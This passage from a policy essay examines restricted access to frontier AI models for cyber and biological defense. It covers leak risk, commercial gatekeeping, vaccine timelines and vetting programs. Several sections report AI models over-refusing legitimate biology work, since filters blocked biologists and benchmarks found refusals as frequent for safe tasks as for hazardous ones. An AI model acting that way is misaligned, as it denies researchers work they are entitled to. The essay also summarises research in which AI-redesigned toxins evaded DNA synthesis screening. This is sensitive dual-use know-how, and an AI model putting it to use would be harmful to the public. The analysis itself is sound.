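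Access could also end suddenly. Ten days after the expansion, the American order barring foreign nationals led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The order didn't specify the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic left its other models running, so Glasswing partners abroad presumably kept Mythos Preview. But a foreign hospital that had built its defenses around Fable 5 would have lost them.

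### Turning access into protection

Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped develop the 2025 framework for differential access, argued a year later that early-access programs were not enough. They compare restricted access to a Covid lockdown, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and many elderly people hadn't taken them. Many people died after the restrictions ended. A head start in software security could be wasted in the same way.

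Ee and Kraprayoon complain that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into defensive capacity at the organizations that need it most. Security companies have little reason to build products for water utilities or port authorities, because these customers are few, poor and all different. AI developers don't know how a water plant works. They therefore want governments to lead an effort modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American program that accelerated Covid vaccines.

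That effort would begin by deciding who gets help first. Priority could go to companies that already protect many customers, such as cloud providers, or to services whose failure would do the most damage, given how long repairs would take. A power grid with good safety systems might recover from an attack in hours, whereas a damaged water plant could take days.

Somebody then has to turn a general model into a tool that a hospital or utility can safely run. Government laboratories could provide digital twins, which are software copies of real control systems, so that engineers can test these tools without putting the real systems at risk. An American health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools that find and patch software flaws in hospitals, and one of its teams is building digital twins of whole hospitals. Governments could also promise to buy tools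 that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to develop them.

Weaker organizations would still need people to install and supervise these tools. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work alongside a utility's staff, and perhaps creating a national service program that trains people and steers them toward such jobs. Part of the money could come from banks and pension funds, which would lose heavily if the open-source software they rely on failed.

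They also want developers to focus on abilities that help defenders more than attackers, such as keeping an inventory of software, sorting alarms and writing patches. This would reduce the conflict behind the symmetry objection, because a developer can give a town a good inventory tool without first vetting its employees.

Most of this is too slow to help during the first head start. Ee and Kraprayoon expected open-weight models to lag by about eight months, but GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview in under five. They also concede that training skilled staff can take years. The investment would help mainly when later, stronger models appear, because a utility that learns to test and install patches quickly can use that skill every time.

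OpenAI has since accepted the main argument. When it announced its $1 billion program of subsidized access in September, it acknowledged that access is useful only if defenders have the training and support to use it. After attacks on American water systems, it had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with technical help. Their teams reviewed code and settings, wrote patches and confirmed the fixes without interrupting water service. OpenAI doesn't say how many utilities took part or how many could continue the work on their own.

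### Leaks

An attacker could reach a restricted model through any organization approved to use it. In May 2026, The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* said that Anthropic was investigating reported unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. A developer that vets its partners carefully may know much less about their contractors.

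Adding participants increases this risk. The earlier comparison of small and large programs used a 0.1% chance of a leak per organization. At 0.5%, also an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak among n independent participants is 1 − 0.995^n, or about 22% for 50 participants and 63% for 200. To expand from 50 to 200 without raising the overall chance, the developer would have to cut each participant's chance to about 0.125%. Anthropic requires new partners to meet its security standards before they get access, but those standards are harder for smaller organizations to meet.

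Leaks may not be independent. If many participants use the same contractor, one break-in could expose all of them, so a leak could do more damage. But there would also be fewer separate places to attack, so the chance of at least one leak could be lower than the formula gives.

The formula also treats every leak as equally bad, but a stolen account with monitored access does less damage than a stolen copy of the model, because the developer can close the account. Developers can therefore accept a fairly high chance of losing an account if the extra participants protect many people and none of them holds a copy of the model.

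An attacker can also use a leaked finding without having access to the model. Details of the PHP and Java flaws got out before the planned date. In each case, many organizations had been helping to prepare for the announcement, though the leak may not have come from any of them, since outsiders can find the same flaw independently. Involving more participants improves protection on the day of the announcement but also increases the number of people who could reveal the flaw before then. Closing an account can't undo such a leak, so maintainers have to publish the patch early.

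### Companies as gatekeepers

A company that decides who may use the best defensive tools also influences who suffers the next break-in. ITMania, citing Rest of World, reports an objection from Chandramouli Dorai of Zoho, an Indian business software company with more than a million customers. He said that limiting such a powerful model to a few institutions excludes the organizations that need it most. Microsoft, which also sells business software, was in Glasswing from the start, so its customers could benefit from the early search for flaws. Zoho's customers had to wait for a different model or for someone else to search Zoho's products. Early access can therefore become a commercial advantage even if nobody intends it to.

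Chatham House describes a broader worry that most governments, central banks and organizations could come to depend on American firms for their security. Those firms have commercial interests, and the US government can overrule them, as it did in June.

OpenAI has responded to complaints about how few organizations have access by admitting more people. In *Daybreak*, OpenAI states that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few" and that defenders everywhere need access. But OpenAI still decides which applicants to approve and keeps its strongest model for a selected group.

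Anthropic presents its limits as temporary. It wants to offer Mythos-level capabilities generally, but said in June that it had not yet built the safeguards needed to do so safely and knew of no other developer that had. In the meantime, it planned to extend access to more infrastructure providers and open-source maintainers, in the United States and abroad, and to approve many more organizations for specific defensive tasks. It did put Fable 5 on general sale that month, but with safeguards that let the company control what defenders may do with it, so wider release only partly solves the problem of private power.

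A central bank that none of these companies has approved can now download GLM-5.3 and search its own software for flaws on its own machines. It no longer needs an American company's permission to use capabilities at the level of Mythos Preview, but it still has to find the staff and computers to use them.

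## Biological defense: which work needs restricted models, and who can be given them

A software flaw exists before anyone attacks it, so a bank with a capable model can find and repair it in advance. Vaccine makers often have to wait for the attack, because they can study families of viruses beforehand but can't finish a vaccine against a virus nobody has seen. A laboratory can't start that part of the work until the first people fall ill, whether it got a restricted model two years earlier or the week before.

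A restriction can still harm these defenders. They may be waiting for approval when an outbreak begins, or they may have needed the model years earlier for research that would have shortened their response. The amount of harm depends on which steps a model can speed up.

### From a genetic sequence to a vaccine

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine was one of the fastest ever developed, and the table shows how long each stage took. Day 0 is January 11, 2020, when scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The last two columns are judgments.

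| Step | Moderna's vaccine | Where AI could save time | Restricted ability needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | weeks before day 0 | Noticing unusual illness in clinic or wastewater data | Rarely |
| Sequencing | day 0 | Working out what the virus's mutations do | Sometimes |
| Design | day 2 | Proposing candidates, above all for unfamiliar viruses | Often |
| First batch for trials | day 27 | Laboratory troubleshooting | Sometimes |
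| Human trials, up to the first proof that it worked | days 65 to 310 | Choosing sites, preparing documents, analyzing results | No |
| US authorization | day 342 | Preparing and reviewing the application | No |
| Mass production and distribution | through 2021 and beyond | Planning production, forecasting demand | Rarely |

Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health designed their COVID-19 vaccine within two days. If a model had designed it instantly, the vaccine would have arrived less than 1% sooner. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, has a goal called the 100 Days Mission, which is for the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. Moderna would have had to save 242 days to meet that goal, and faster design could have saved only two.

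Trials took most of the time. The largest enrolled about 30,000 volunteers, and researchers had to wait until enough of them caught the virus in daily life to compare the vaccinated group with the rest. A model can suggest places where the virus is spreading, but it can't speed up the immune response.

AI companies accept much of this. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that many delays in drug development stem more from policy and operations than from science. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, expects real laboratory work to remain the final test for a while, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no drug designed entirely by AI had passed a phase 3 trial, the large kind that shows whether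 a treatment works. Few such drugs had entered trials, so this partly reflects how new the method is.

Moderna's two-day design was also unusually fast, because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which protein to target. With an unfamiliar virus, design could be the longest step, as decades of failed work on HIV vaccines suggest, and a better model might save years. The delay from restricting design models could therefore range from almost nothing to years, depending on the virus.

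### Protection that needs no restricted model

Some defenses work against viruses that nobody has identified yet. Well-fitted respirators and good classroom air filters remove particles whichever virus they carry. Health agencies can test wastewater for signs of new infections, and governments can pay for vaccine factories that can switch between products. Most of the time in this work goes to purchasing, construction and training, which an AI model with virology skills would do little to speed up.

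Here a delay helps defenders even if they wait as long as attackers do for the model, as in the last of the five cases in the exposure-window arithmetic. If a city installs air filters in ten schools a week, a restriction that holds off attackers for 90 days gives the city time to equip about 130 more schools. The city loses nothing by not having the restricted model during that time.

However, governments don't always use the time they have. The United States handed out much of its national stockpile of respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and still hadn't replaced them when Covid-19 arrived more than ten years later. Restricting a model can gain only a few months, which won't help unless somebody has already approved the money.

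AI can help with planning. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* gives approved groups free use of GPT-Rosalind, the company's life-sciences model, for purposes that include monitoring outbreaks, modeling how diseases spread, and measures other than drugs and vaccines. A general model could probably also do much of this planning, because forecasting hospital admissions, for example, doesn't require knowing how to alter a virus.

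Developers can avoid restricting such work if they keep their restrictions narrow. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that biological AI tools don't all carry the same risk. The brief focuses on tools that contribute significantly to designing or engineering biological material, or to planning experiments.

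### Defensive work that resembles attack

Other defenders need the abilities that developers worry about most. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists measured how mutations changed how tightly the virus bound to human cells, then built models to predict which variants would spread more easily and which antibody treatments would stop working. Health agencies could use the predictions to decide which variants to prepare for. The work was slow and needed specialists, so a capable AI model could have sped it up. But predictions about which mutations make a virus more dangerous could also help someone who wants to create a dangerous virus.

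Vaccine and antibody designers have a similar problem. An antibody is a protein that attaches to a target such as a virus, and designing one takes some of the same skills as designing a harmful protein. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds two examples from ordinary medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A model that refuses to discuss growing a pathogen can't help a live-vaccine laboratory find out why its cultures die.

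A protein designer may not lose much by using a less restricted model, though this is uncertain. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted organizations, scored 85.1% on designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, while Opus 5.5, a general model, scored 82.6%. That 2.5-point gap is smaller than the 6-point gain from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, so ordinary customers might get less help with the same work than the tested model gave.

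Some defenders look for ways past a safeguard. People who test the screening of DNA orders have to produce designs that the screening might miss, much as software maintainers need exploits to check their patches. Their results are useful to attackers as well as defenders until someone fixes the screening.

### When models refuse biologists

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions. A filter checked each request and sent any it identified as biology to a less capable model, a process Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic said it knew this would frustrate biologists. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the filter. Launching with the block gave programmers and lawyers earlier access to Fable 5 but left biologists with a weaker model for their biology questions.

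On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower filter that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Patients could now ask about their lab results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology. The 85% figure therefore doesn't show how much vaccine researchers benefited, and they could have seen no improvement if their requests were among the remaining 15%. According to its support page, Anthropic still advised professional biologists against using Fable 5.1, which came out in September.

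Biologists had trouble with other models too. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware on using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration." LatchBio makes software for biologists and has a commercial interest in fewer refusals, but its test, BioSecBench-Refusal, penalizes models for refusing too little. The test has 61 legitimate analyses adapted from published research and 46 invented projects that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard.

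LatchBio tested 16 combinations of a model and its surrounding software. These refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused legitimate tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often, so the refusals delayed biologists without reliably stopping dangerous projects. The hazards were deliberately concealed, so the same models might do much better against someone who openly asked for a weapon.

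Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had begun to reason about the task. Models that did reason about it seemed to recognize more of the real threats. Security responders at Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when filters blocked logs that a model might have identified as evidence of a break-in. In both fields, better filters could shorten the defenders' delay without helping attackers.

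SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tries to define what a better filter should do. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, asked 15 specialists with doctorates to write 542 test questions, and sorted them by who should get an answer:

- Models should refuse 249 questions no matter who asks, because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe.
- They should answer another 149 for verified researchers but refuse the general public.
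- The remaining 144 cover related biology that anyone should be able to ask about.

These numbers describe only the test. In biology as a whole, harmless questions far outnumber dangerous ones. Vetting matters only for the 149 questions in the middle, because a provider that can't verify researchers has to either refuse all 149 or answer them for everyone.

### Leaving viruses out of a model

The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, took a more drastic precaution with Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA from across the living world. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data. In their tests, the model was poor at predicting these viruses' sequences and the effects of their mutations.

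Vaccine researchers would want those predictions. Scientists can use Evo 2 to estimate whether a mutation in a human gene is harmful, but those studying a flu virus have to find another model or train one. It is hard to estimate how much research is lost, partly because other protein models did learn from viruses. Vetting researchers can't reduce this loss, because the knowledge isn't in the model.

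Leaving viral genomes out of Evo 2's training data also gives limited protection. Anyone can download the model, and public databases contain many viral genomes, so a skilled group with enough computing power could train it further on them. The omission would delay such a group for as long as the extra training takes. It would do more to stop someone who can run a model but can't train one.

Some scientists would rather control sensitive biological data than leave gaps in AI models. Axios reports that an international group of more than 100 has called for tighter controls on such data when it is used to train AI. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares a proposal in *Science* to govern this data with a proposal to govern the finished tools. If approved researchers could get the data, they could train a specialized model for vaccine work while the public version went without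 it. They would also have to protect the specialized model from theft.

### A security patch for DNA orders

Biologists usually order long pieces of DNA from companies, many of which check each order against known dangerous sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls DNA synthesis a choke point because it is where a design on a computer becomes physical material. But AI can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, and a screen that looks for resemblance to known sequences can miss it even though the protein may still work.

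The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and two colleagues ran a test before a workshop in October 2023. They used AI to generate alternative versions of the toxin ricin, and nearly all of them passed the screening at four DNA companies. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them they probably shouldn't distribute their paper on the test.

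The researchers expanded the test into a larger study and brought in the people who could fix the problem. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes how they redesigned 72 legally controlled proteins with design models that anyone could download. They then ran the new sequences through screening software, which missed thousands of them. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that up to 100% of ricin-like proteins evaded detection, though that is the worst result for one toxin, not an average.

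The team then worked with the software's makers to update their databases and adjust their programs. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports. The earlier figure of zero and the 97% describe different sets of sequences, so they can't be compared directly. All the designs were computer predictions, so the researchers can't say how many of the proteins would have worked, and some of those that slipped through might have been harmless.

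Microsoft calls this a "cybersecurity-style response". As with the React flaw, the people who could fix the weakness learned of it before the public did. The React developers published after four days, whereas the *Science* paper appeared about two years after the first ricin test, although a preprint had come out in December 2024.

The researchers also withheld more than a software team normally would. Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and code. It sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, checks who is asking for it and why, and makes approved users sign an agreement. This gives attackers less to work from than a published software patch does, but other scientists have to apply before they can fully check the results.

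A repaired screening tool protects people only if DNA companies use it. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) noted that most screening was still voluntary and that standards varied between companies. A DNA company that doesn't screen is like the hospital that doesn't install its patches, except that it can endanger people anywhere, not mainly itself and its own patients. Governments could require screening without restricting any AI model.

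The screen also needs to recognize dangerous proteins that aren't redesigned versions of known toxins. An expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting entirely new ones is a significant challenge for the future. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is using GPT-Rosalind to work on part of this problem, by screening for what a sequence does instead of what it looks like. Wittmann and colleagues didn't need permission to use their design tools. If such tools were restricted, the people who test the screens would need vetted access to keep up with attackers who had older copies.

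### What AI has given beginners

The value of restricting a biological model depends on how much attackers would gain from it. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI models from mid-2025, and fixed their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. They describe it as the largest public trial of its kind.

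In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five. AI evidently didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but there were too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss to a gain of six percentage points, which would nearly double the completion rate.

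The trial studied beginners, so it can't show how much AI helps experts. A beginner may fail because of clumsy pipetting or a contaminated sample, and good advice doesn't fix either. A trained virologist already has the manual skills and may lack one piece of specialized knowledge that a model can supply. AI could therefore help experts more than it helps beginners.

The models in the trial are also more than a year old. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes a clear rise in biology test scores from one generation of models to the next, on tasks from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines. Some newer models score lower than older ones, but only because their safeguards make them refuse. By Anthropic's own assessment, Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find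 elsewhere. The models' good test scores in 2025 didn't lead to laboratory success for the beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial, so a new trial with 2026 models would be very useful.

If beginners fail even with a model's help, the case for restricting models to stop unskilled attackers is weaker in biology than in software. Restrictions probably matter most against people with scientific training who lack a particular specialty, whom Shevlane and Dafoe would place in their "Goldilocks zone". State weapons programs have their own specialists, though a model could still speed up their work. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain such programs.

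### How developers vet life scientists

OpenAI first treated a model as High risk in biology in July 2025, seven months before it did so in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers". The program offers less restricted models to selected institutions that already have an OpenAI service agreement and can show adequate biosafety and security. An independent scientist can't join by uploading a driver's license, as a hobbyist could with Daybreak Blue.

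GPT-Rosalind followed in April 2026, at first for selected business customers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organization's behalf. The research also has to fit the institution's mission, so a cancer hospital that asked for help with an animal virus would presumably have to explain why.

On May 29, as Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reported, OpenAI extended the model to outside developers of defensive tools and to government agencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names some of the users:

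- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how the model can help it find promising drugs and vaccines, which it then checks with simulations and experiments.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to screen altered enzymes for treatments and to study emerging threats.
- CEPI has access for its 100 Days Mission, including work on the Ebola outbreak that was under way at the time.

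Applicants from any country can join. OpenAI hasn't reported how much time any of these partners saved. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI promises to create more ways for institutions with the right mission, expertise and safeguards to get access.

Anthropic offered its strongest models to biologists later than to cyber defenders. An earlier Anthropic report states that the company had already exempted some users from its biology filters after checking by hand that their organizations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. But when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to cyber defenders in April 2026, it had no comparable program for life scientists. On August 27, more than four months after the first software defenders got access, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company was building one with the US government and had enrolled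 its first participants. Until then, biologists outside the program had to use Opus models.

By mid-November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. On a general test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards made little difference. The gap would surely be larger on a virology test. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor safety, which could deter a company with unpatented drug designs. For now, it describes an exception only for some cybersecurity customers.

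Nobody appears to have published how long approval takes in either company's biology program. A vaccine group can apply years before it needs the model, so a wait of several weeks would rarely matter. That wait would matter during an outbreak, so health agencies, like incident responders, have reason to get approval in advance.

### Rules for specialized tools

Biologists use specialized AI models as well as general-purpose ones. University laboratories develop models for designing proteins or predicting their shapes, and often let anyone download them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes that access to these tools should depend on their level of risk. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, explains that only validated users would get the models that contribute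 to biosecurity risks. The paper draws on interviews with more than 20 experts.

A university group may find this much harder than OpenAI does. It has to host the model on its own machines, check applicants and watch for misuse, usually without a budget for any of it. It also loses control of the model once an approved user downloads a copy. A shared platform could take over some of the work. CEPI plans one for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a collection of data and AI tools for researchers, health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world. Access will be tiered by how much harm someone could do with each dataset or tool.

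Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, go further and argue that content filters don't suit biology. Nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do from its sequence, so a filter can't reliably distinguish a dangerous design from a harmless one. They propose a three-tier system modeled on banks' checks against money laundering, which cover who the customer is and whether the activity makes sense.

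Their premise is strongest for specialized design tools, whose output is a string of letters. A chat model usually also receives a description of the project, and BioSecBench-Refusal suggests that the description provides some useful information. Checks on people also fail. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays a *New York Times* report, describes scientists who hid their locations and the purpose of their work. Some requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to both civilian and military institutions.

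Anthropic closed the accounts although it couldn't tell whether the scientists meant harm. One had wanted help with a grant proposal for virus research that could have had a legitimate purpose. The concealment gave Anthropic a reason to act that the science alone didn't. The case also shows a risk of providing access through intermediaries. Software security vendors can use a model on behalf of small customers, but a platform for biologists that doesn't check its users can hide the people a developer most wants to identify.

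### Building defenses as fast as the threat

Vetted access gives existing defenders better tools but doesn't increase the number of defenders. Red Queen Bio, a company that grew out of the biotechnology firm HelixNano, wants biological defenses to grow at the same rate as AI capabilities, which it calls "defensive co-scaling". According to TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity*, the company plans to use leading AI models and automated laboratories to map the biological threats that AI could make possible and develop medical countermeasures before anyone exploits those threats.

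If it works, some of the slow steps would happen before an outbreak. A company might finish laboratory tests and early safety trials of an antibody while the threat was still hypothetical. Moderna took 65 days to reach its first volunteer and could have saved most of that time if a suitable vaccine had already been developed. Larger trials would be harder to do in advance, because nobody can show that a vaccine prevents a disease that isn't circulating.

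Red Queen Bio's plan to map the threats a new model could create depends on using that model before attackers do, and without the usual refusals. A restriction that delayed the company as long as everyone else would defeat the plan's purpose. The map would also help an attacker, so the company would have to guard it as carefully as the model.

Funding is another obstacle. The $15 million is small compared with the cost of developing one vaccine, let alone a collection of them. Few customers will pay for protection against diseases that don't exist, so governments would probably have to buy most of it. As lead investor, OpenAI has a stake in the idea that defenses can keep pace with its models.

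### How biology differs from software security

AI developers should find it easier to check biologists than programmers. Many good researchers search for software flaws at home, but work with dangerous pathogens requires a laboratory. The laboratory usually belongs to a university, company or government agency that knows its staff, has safety rules and can confirm what a project is for. There are also far fewer such laboratories than organizations with software to protect.

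That advantage shrinks when a developer restricts too much. Fable's filters cover drug design and toxicology as well as virology, so the people who need approval include much of the pharmaceutical industry. If the filters blocked only the kind of questions SecureBio would reserve for verified researchers, the developer would have fewer applicants and could check each one more thoroughly.

There is reason to vet users of restricted biology models thoroughly, because a mistake may be impossible to undo. Closing a misused account does not stop a virus that is already spreading. A vaccine, the nearest equivalent to a software patch, has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. As in other fields, a leak becomes more likely as an access program admits more people, but a risk that would be tolerable in a program for software security could be far too high in biology.

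An institution's endorsement doesn't guarantee that a researcher is trustworthy either. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the US Army's biodefense institute. He died before a trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, an attacker would have passed every check that OpenAI and Anthropic now describe, since Ivins had a real identity, a respected employer and a defensive purpose for his work.

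Monitoring and limits on what each user may do can reduce this danger. A scientist approved to design antibodies against flu doesn't need a model that answers questions about how to make flu more contagious. Developers could also keep the least restricted models with a few laboratories, such as Livermore, which would design vaccine candidates and pass them to manufacturers. The manufacturers could make a vaccine from its design and instructions without access to the model that produced it, just as a school with a PHP website could install the repair without GPT-5.6 Sol.
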